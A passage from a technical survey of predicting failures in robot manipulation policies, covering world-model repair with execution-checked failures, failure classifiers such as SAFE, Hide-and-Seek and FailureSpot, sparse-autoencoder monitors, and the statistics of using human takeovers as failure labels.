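*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)),

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. The data therefore doesn't force a model to learn what a different action would do.

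When a failing action is added for the same scene, a predictor that ignores the action has to give both attempts the same probability of success. Its best choice is 0.5, no better than guessing, while a predictor that uses the action can bring the log loss close to zero. This argument concerns what the data allows, not what a particular network will learn, since a network may also pick up the effects of actions from similar scenes.

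### Training on failures checked by execution

Xu, Hu and colleagues build such pairs with a method called CureWM. As in the previous section, they perturb successful demonstrations and execute each altered version to check the outcome. Each version keeps the original actions up to a chosen moment. They then use the failures and successes, along with the world model's original data, to fine-tune the world model rather than to train a failure predictor.

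The main tests used Cosmos Policy, which outputs actions, future images and a value that should be higher when the task will succeed. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, the researchers collected 484 failures confirmed by execution. After further training on the official data alone, the model still gave 80% of these failures a value above 0.5. Its values averaged 0.605 for successes and 0.602 for failures, so they hardly distinguished good actions from bad ones.

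With CureWM, the share of failures with values above 0.5 fell to 30% in the main model and ranged from 30% to 43% across four separately trained models. The next table compares the main model with the one trained only on official data. AUC measures how well the values rank successes above failures.

| Task set | Failures rated likely successes | Successes rated likely failures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
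| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The perturbed training demonstrations came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the gains on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object show some transfer. But on LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model also classified more successes as failures. When the perturbation was a tilted wrist, the share of successes misclassified this way rose from 35% to 68%. On LIBERO-10, the model classifies nearly everything as a failure, which is the only reason it seems to have almost no optimism bias. Its ranking of successes and failures there is close to chance.

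A model can become more pessimistic without getting better at telling failures from successes. The researchers showed this by training a model with every perturbed attempt labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, this model was less optimistic than CureWM, but it also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147. On new failures, its values for successes and failures differed by 0.103 on average, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. Checking each outcome by execution therefore made the model much better at separating successes from failures.

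The source of the training failures also mattered. Training on 140 perturbed demonstrations that failed produced a gap of 0.124 between successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for 140 failures of the policy itself. However, the test failures came from the same kinds of perturbation as CureWM's training data, which gave the perturbed demonstrations an advantage. When the researchers removed one kind of perturbation from training, the model still improved on some of the excluded failures but not on others. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines scripted mistakes, for variety, with failures of half-trained policies, for subtler errors near the boundary between success and failure.

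CureWM improved the generated videos less than the values, though the videos matter more for training data. On 231 of the LIBERO-Goal failures, the share with values above 0.5 fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of generated outcomes that looked more like success than failure fell only from 56% to 45%. For tilted wrists, 82% of generated outcomes still looked more like success. Unless someone relabelled these clips, a failure predictor could learn from successful-looking videos labelled as failures.

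Results on a real arm moving a cup were better. Another world model, Ctrl-World, initially generated success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 failing actions, and after repair it did so for 10 of 30. But the researchers had to run 140 perturbed attempts on the robot to collect the training and test data, and 107 of them failed. Repairing a world model this way therefore requires some of the real failures that generated ones are meant to replace.

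### Searching for a failure in the starting noise

The same action can lead to success or failure. For instance, dropping an open bag of coffee beans onto a table may or may not spill them, and a few randomly generated videos may all show the beans staying in. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the spill by changing the noise from which the video starts, which alone determines the video when the image and actions are fixed.

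A vision-language model watches each generated video and answers whether it shows a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill". The score is

log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

and the program repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise it. Without a further constraint, the search can produce noise unlike any used in training, and the video becomes implausible. A second term therefore keeps the noise statistically normal. Their robot model uses 57,600 noise values, so the length of a normal noise vector is close to √57,600, or 240. The program penalises departures from this length, as well as patterns that random noise would rarely contain.

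With this steering, the generated videos showed 94% of the recorded real failures as failures, up from 54%. The search found no spills for a closed bag or for sticky sweets, so it was not simply producing spills everywhere. However, the robot model had trained on both successes and failures of the six tasks in the test. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not generate one even with steering. A team without recorded failures to train on would probably run into the same limit.

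Seo and colleagues used the method to choose better training demonstrations for a policy, not to train a failure predictor. Generating one video takes several minutes with current models. The search can also raise the score without meaningfully changing the video, so anyone using these clips as training data would need to check separately what they show.

### Failing in the wrong way

A team could also let its policy act inside a world model and record the failures that occur. At each step, the policy chooses an action based on the generated images, and the model generates the next ones. This should produce the policy's own mistakes rather than scripted ones, if the policy fails in the world model as it does in the real world.

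*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven world models. Its largest comparison used five policies on 20 tasks from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that served as the reference. Failures were sorted into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The rates of each type in the world models differed from those in the simulator by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points when the simulator was rerun.

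The models were even worse at showing where in a task each policy tends to fail. Their correlation with the simulator on this measure ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 between repeated simulator runs. Even the model that best tracked the policies' success rates reached only 0.05. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator rollouts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%. DreamDojo's rollouts would therefore give a failure predictor many examples of placement errors but few of the grasping errors that were most common in the simulator.

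The models also missed changes that made a policy unreliable. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the models' predictions understated the change. The researchers had chosen pairs with large changes, which made understatement more likely, but repeated simulator runs reproduced those changes almost exactly. Failures collected from these models would therefore include too few from the conditions in which the policy most needs a monitor.

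## Learning from a few real failures and human takeovers

Real failures show how a policy goes wrong, which scripts and world models often don't reproduce. A few dozen can be enough to train a small classifier, but someone has to decide which moments in each recording count as failure.

### Most of a failed rollout looks normal

A robot that drops a mug on the way to a microwave has usually approached, grasped and lifted the mug correctly. In the simulated failures that Park and colleagues studied, the failure began on average 40% of the way through the attempt with one policy and 48% with another. But most recordings are labelled only with the overall result, and the easiest way to train on them is to copy that label to every step, which marks the correct approach and grasp as failures too.

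Suppose a team has 50 failed and 50 successful rollouts of 100 steps each, and the mistake in every failed rollout happens at step 45. The failed rollouts contribute 2,200 normal steps labelled "failure", and the successful ones contribute 5,000 normal steps labelled "success". If all these steps look alike, a classifier that minimises the log loss gives each of them a failure probability of 2,200/7,200, or 31%. Steps after the mistake get a probability near 100%, so with enough data the classifier still ranks them above normal steps. With few failures, the network may fit the mislabelled steps by memorising something irrelevant, such as where the mug stood in the failed rollouts.

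These labels are right for a classifier that predicts whether the rollout will fail, which is how Römer and colleagues define the job, but wrong for one that recognises whether the robot is failing now. Even for prediction, an early step can help only if it differs from the early steps of successful rollouts, for example because the grip is slightly loose.

### SAFE: one label for every step

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure classifier for vision-language-action models, trained by labelling every step of a rollout with the rollout's final result. Its input is the policy's internal features, taken from the last layer before the policy turns them into actions, rather than camera images. When the researchers plotted these features for one simulated policy, those from failed rollouts of different tasks drifted into the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". A classifier trained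 on some tasks might therefore recognise failures in others.

SAFE has two versions. One is an LSTM, a small network with a memory, which reads the features in order and trains with the log loss at every step. The other is a plain network (MLP) that gives each step a value *q*ₜ between 0 and 1 and adds these up, so that *s*ₜ = *q*₁ + … + *q*ₜ. Its loss is

Σₜ (*t* − *s*ₜ) for a failed rollout and Σₜ *s*ₜ for a successful one.

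Training raises the total in failures and lowers it in successes, with extra weight on whichever outcome is rarer. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

The running total gives early steps much more influence than late ones, because *q*₁ is part of every total and the last value is part of only one. In the 100-step example, 68% of the weight on a failed rollout falls on the 44 steps before anything has gone wrong.

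With one policy, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first time step. At that point the features can reflect only the scene, the instruction and the policy's first plan. An alarm this early may be correct if the task is too hard for the policy, but it can't be a response to a mistake.

### Hide-and-Seek: comparing the worst moments

Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, also needs only the overall result of each rollout. It assumes that a failed rollout contains at least one moment that looks worse than anything in a successful one. An LSTM trained with two losses gives every step a score between 0 and 1.

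Let *f*ₜ be the scores in a failed rollout and *u*ₜ those in a successful one. The first loss compares their highest scores:

*L*_inter = max(0, *m* − maxₜ *f*ₜ + maxₜ *u*ₜ).

The second works within the failed rollout. It takes the step with the largest rise, *f*ₜ − *f*ₜ₋₁, as the estimated failure onset, *t*\*, and compares the average scores on either side:

*L*_intra = max(0, *m*′ − average of *f*ₜ from *t*\* on + average of *f*ₜ before *t*\*).

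Training minimises *L*_inter + λ*L*_intra over many pairs of rollouts, where λ is a small weight. The margins *m* and *m*′ set how far apart the scores should be.

For example, suppose the failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the successful one has 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With *m* = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training reduces this loss by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.3, and the loss does not directly affect the scores of the normal early steps. In the failed rollout, the score rises most at the fourth step. The scores average 0.75 from that step on and 0.13 before it, a gap of 0.62. This is larger than *m*′ = 0.5, so the second loss is zero.

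The estimated onset comes from the network's own scores, which are meaningless at the start of training, so Park and colleagues use only the first loss for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data. The second loss alone reaches a balanced accuracy of only 58% for OpenVLA and 60% for π0, two vision-language-action models. The first loss alone reaches 83% and 86%, and both losses together reach 84% and 89%.

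On average, alarms came before the annotated onset by 2% to 8% of the rollout. GPT-5.2 made the annotations with access to the full videos. Four people agreed with the annotations in 90.7% of ratings, but they saw GPT-5.2's answer before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

To measure the harm from labelling every step with the overall result, the researchers trained the same network on labels copied this way. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both policies. SAFE's MLP also uses copied labels, but it scored only four to five points below Hide-and-Seek in the same tests. Most of the 19-point drop must therefore come from how the comparison network used the labels, rather than from the labels themselves.

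### FailureSpot: asking people about the unclear cases

People can also mark the failing steps directly, which gives the clearest labels but takes time. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, reduce the work by choosing which rollouts people should look at:

1. A program gives every step a rough score based on the policy's actions. The score combines disagreement between overlapping action chunks with the size of the planned movements.
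2. A small network learns to predict this score from the policy's features, without any human labels.
3. The network outputs a failure probability *p* for each step of every training rollout. Its uncertainty is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.20 at *p* = 0.05.
4. People label the rollouts with the highest average uncertainty, step by step.
5. The network trains further on those labels.

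A step counts as failing once the robot stops making progress. If the robot recovers and completes the task, only the steps between the mistake and the recovery count as failing.

The experiments used 150 simulated rollouts of three tasks, 90 of them for training. The labelling budget was 15%, which is about 14 rollouts if it refers to the training set or 23 if it refers to all 150. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 50 is chance) on seven unseen tasks. For FailureSpot and SAFE, it gives the better result from an MLP and an LSTM.

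| Policy | What the score has to rank | FailureSpot | SAFE | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Whole rollouts | 81.8 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| π0 | Single steps | 90.5 | 76.6 | 69.8 |
| π0-FAST | Whole rollouts | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.1 |
| π0-FAST | Single steps | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.5 |
| OpenVLA | Whole rollouts | 56.1 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| OpenVLA | Single steps | 66.5 | 67.7 | 63.4 |

The gains are large with π0 but absent with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA does worse because it outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare.

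When people labelled randomly chosen π0 rollouts instead of uncertain ones, the MLP's AUC for single steps fell from 90.5 to 78.3. The rough action score alone had an AUC of only 30.7. Because this is below 50, reversing the score would have worked better. One likely reason is that the score rises with the size of the movements, so a robot that has stopped moving looks safe.

FailureSpot saves annotators' time but does not reduce the number of failures the robot must produce. The π0 policy failed in 18.6% of rollouts, so 90 training rollouts would contain about 17 failures. At a failure rate of 2%, they would contain about two.

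### Training on the moments before the mistake

Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot both try to avoid counting normal-looking early steps as failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that those are the steps a predictor should learn from. They reason that a network trained on steps after the mistake learns what a failed attempt looks like, but to give an early warning it has to recognise an attempt that is about to fail.

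They compared four ways to label a failed rollout, given the time at which a person judged that it had failed:

| Method | Steps before the failure | Steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | All "failure" | "Failure" |
| Post-onset | "Failure" only in a short window just before | "Failure" |
| Onset | "Failure" only in a short window just before | Left out |
| Pre-onset | All "failure" | Left out |

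The last two methods leave out later steps because calling them successes would contradict the other labels. Training on the part before the failure improved early detection by up to 30% over the best competing learned method, at the same false alarm rate.

The results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, because the two methods target different moments. If a bad grasp leads to a drop several seconds later, the steps in between contain a useful warning. A sudden slip from a good grasp gives no such warning, so labelling the earlier steps as failures only adds noise. The best labels therefore depend on how a robot's failures develop. Podolinsky and colleagues had 3,180 annotated rollouts, but a team with only a handful of recordings may not know how its robot's failures develop.

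### Failure-trained classifiers and novelty scores

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek both did better on average than novelty scores. But in both comparisons, the researchers gave the novelty scores failure data as well. For distance scores, they used

(distance to past successes) − (distance to past failures).

The adapted versions of logpZO and random network distillation each train one model on successes and another on failures, then subtract the failure model's score from the success model's. In terms of Bayes' rule, the adapted scores use information about both P(*x* | *S*) and P(*x* | *F*). The comparisons therefore test different ways to use recorded failures and don't test whether the failures were worth collecting.

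The following table gives the AUCs from *SAFE*. "Seen" tasks supplied training data, and "unseen" ones did not.

| Test | SAFE | Best distance score | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, seen tasks | 82.3 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| Simulation, unseen tasks | 78.0 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Real arm, seen tasks | 86.8 | 80.4 | 64.4 |
| Real arm, unseen tasks | 64.2 | 60.3 | 52.2 |

In simulation, SAFE leads by one point on seen tasks and about four on unseen ones. The 82.3 comes from its LSTM version and the 78.0 from its MLP version, but using either version for both rows would lower the results by at most one point. The researchers tuned every method on the seen-task test rollouts, so the seen-task results are probably a little too high.

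The real-arm results are less encouraging. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, but even with 390 failures in total, the predictor scored only 64.2 on tasks left out of training. The plotted features also showed no clear failure zone. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, one policy failed mainly by swinging the arm into odd positions and out of view, which looks much the same in any task.

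Each cell gives the balanced accuracy Park and colleagues reported on seen tasks, then on unseen ones. The last column shows the best of five novelty scores in each case, which favours novelty scoring.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE (MLP) | Best novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 85%, 83% | 82%, 78% | 76%, 64% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 89%, 89% | 87%, 80% | 79%, 68% |
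| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 86%, 71% | 79%, 64% | 64%, 70% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 97%, 91% | 99%, 80% | 70%, 68% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 97%, 97% | 78%, 88% | 90%, 84% |

For π0 on unseen tasks, the best novelty score was logpZO, at 68% compared with 89% for Hide-and-Seek. But on VLABench, a simple distance score was only one point behind Hide-and-Seek on unseen tasks and ahead of SAFE. The rankings also change between papers. In Ma and colleagues' tests with π0-FAST, logpZO ranked whole rollouts better than SAFE on both seen and unseen tasks, but SAFE ranked single steps better.

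Rao and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, are better evidence of how much training on real failures helps. At about the same false alarm rate, SAFE's detection rate was only two percentage points higher than that of accel, which uses no failures for training. But the two methods use different signals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failure data either. That would require testing the same classifier or score with and without failure data.

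### Policies that fail often

Failures were not scarce in any of these benchmarks. Park and colleagues' policies succeeded in 40% to 84% of rollouts. Their 210 training rollouts with π0 would contain about 33 failures, and their 72 training rollouts with real cubes would contain about 28. SAFE dropped one simulated task, picking up a Coke can, because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. A team would struggle to find training failures with a policy that reliable.

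A weak policy's failures may also be easier to detect. A policy that fails half the time often freezes or swings its arm about, while one that fails in 2% of rollouts may fail mainly through small placement errors. These benchmarks can't show whether the classifiers would work as well on those small errors.

The target false alarm rates are also high. Park and colleagues averaged their results over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. In the earlier example with 980 successes, even the 15% target would allow 147 false alarms.

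With SAFE, false alarms on unseen tasks exceeded the target in three of five benchmarks. Podolinsky and colleagues tried to limit both false alarms and late or missed detections. On unseen tasks, their false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs where their method found a valid threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods.

### A monitor trained on at most 14 failures

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from far fewer failures. Their monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a policy's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. With OpenVLA, about 50 of the 16,384 numbers are active at once. The researchers keep only the numbers that match a concept a person can name, such as "gripper closing next", and the concept must be present in at least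 90% of the cases where the number is active.

The monitor records which of these numbers are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. A logistic model turns this record into a failure score. Because the model adds up each concept's contribution, an operator can see which concepts contributed to the alarm. For example, the policy may have planned to close the gripper when none of its features indicated that the bowl was within reach.

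The method automatically sets the failure onset at either the moment the robot last dropped the object or the moment when 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever came first. If 90% of successes have grasped the bowl by step 60 and the failed rollout never grasps it, the onset is at step 60 at the latest. The method labels steps after the onset as failures and leaves earlier steps out of training.

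A real robot arm running π0.5 failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack two cups inside a third. For each attempt, the researchers trained a monitor on all the other attempts at that task, so each monitor learned from at most 11 failures on the pot task or 14 on the cup task.

| Task | Main monitor, AUC (95% interval) | Best variant, AUC (95% interval) | Failures caught by best variant | False alarms |
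|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot and lid | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.84 (0.64–1.00) | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successes |
| Cups | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0.70 (0.49–0.90) | 8 of 14 | 1 in 8 successes |

The main monitor may be no better than chance on either task. The researchers fixed the variants before training but picked the best one for each task after seeing the results, so its reported accuracy is probably too high. On the cup task, the best variant detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first.

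Ahmed and colleagues then checked whether the small number of attempts was the cause. They cut their simulated OpenVLA data to eight successes and either 11 or 14 failures, and repeated the test. The median AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. On the real arm, training on 14 attempts worked no better than training on six or ten. They concluded that more attempts would not have helped.

They blame the length of the recordings instead. An operator stopped each failing attempt on the real arm about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure. The simulated failures ran to the time limit, and 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began.

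This explanation is plausible but not proven. The shrunken tests still used the sparse autoencoder and concept names from the full simulated data, so only the last stage of training had few examples. A real arm also differs from a simulator in many ways, and a comparison of six to 14 attempts can't show what would happen with 100. Stopping early also makes the test harder, because the monitor has only two seconds to react. Cutting off the simulated failures two seconds after they begin would show how much of the difference comes from the early stops.

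### Human takeovers as labels

Many robots already work under supervision, and each time an operator takes over, the robot's log can record when a person thought the policy needed help. To get similar information for SAFE's tests, annotators watched videos of failed rollouts and marked when they would have stepped in. Some cases were hard to judge, including a few rollouts that looked fine until time ran out. If a robot kept missing an object, the annotators waited for a few attempts before marking a failure, and if it froze, they waited a few seconds.

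A takeover provides this judgement without extra work, along with a demonstration of how to correct the problem. The timing needs some adjustment because people take time to react. If an operator responds after two seconds and the robot takes 20 steps a second, the last 40 steps before the takeover already show the mistake.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Sirius-Fleet; Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predate the classifiers described here. Both concern robots that keep learning while people supervise them, and *SAFE* lists both among methods that train on failures as well as successes.

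Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, predict failure with a value function instead. A value function *V*(*x*) can estimate the chance of success from a situation *x*. One way to train it is to make each value match the next,

*V*(*x*ₜ) ≈ *V*(*x*ₜ₊₁),

with a final value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If eight in ten rollouts that pass through a certain kind of grasp end well, its value should be about 0.8, even in a rollout that later fails. This avoids labelling a normal grasp as a failure, but it needs to know how each rollout ended.

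When an operator takes over, nobody can see whether the policy would have failed. It could have recovered. Ma and colleagues' labelling rules allow for rollouts that go wrong and still end in success, and a policy that freezes may start moving again. The log looks the same whether the operator prevented a failure or a recovery.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts would fail without human intervention. A cautious operator takes over in 18 of those 20 and in 30 others that would have succeeded.

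| Without help, the rollout would have | Operator took over | Operator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 18 | 2 |
| Succeeded | 30 | 950 |

The log contains 48 takeovers, two failures and 950 successes. The team can conclude only that between two and 50 of the 1,000 rollouts would have failed without the takeovers, a failure rate of 0.2% to 5%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

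If the team counts every takeover as a failure, it will also misjudge its predictors. A perfect predictor, which raises an alarm in exactly the 20 rollouts that would fail without a takeover, appears to miss 30 of the 50 labeled failures. A predictor that copies the operator appears to miss only two, although 30 of its 48 alarms are unnecessary. Training on these labels therefore trains a predictor to recognize when this operator would take over, which may be useful for sharing work between people and robots but isn't the same as predicting failure.

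The same problem arises when the predictor itself triggers the takeovers, as in Diff-DAgger. Each alarm ends the policy's attempt before anyone can see whether it would have failed, so the team can't count false alarms. It can still count misses, because those rollouts continue until they fail.

One remedy is to let some rollouts continue. If the operator does not intervene in a random quarter of the 48 cases, 12 rollouts run to the end, and on average 4.5 of them fail. Multiplying the number of observed failures by four gives an estimate of the preventable failures in all 48 cases. This estimate averages 18, the correct number, but is very uncertain. Five failures in 12, for example, would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 15% to 72%. The extra recordings would also show the later part of each failure, which Ahmed and colleagues' operator cut off. But the team would have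 to accept four or five failures it could have prevented. That may be reasonable when a cube lands beside a tray, but not when a robot has turned on the wrong burner.
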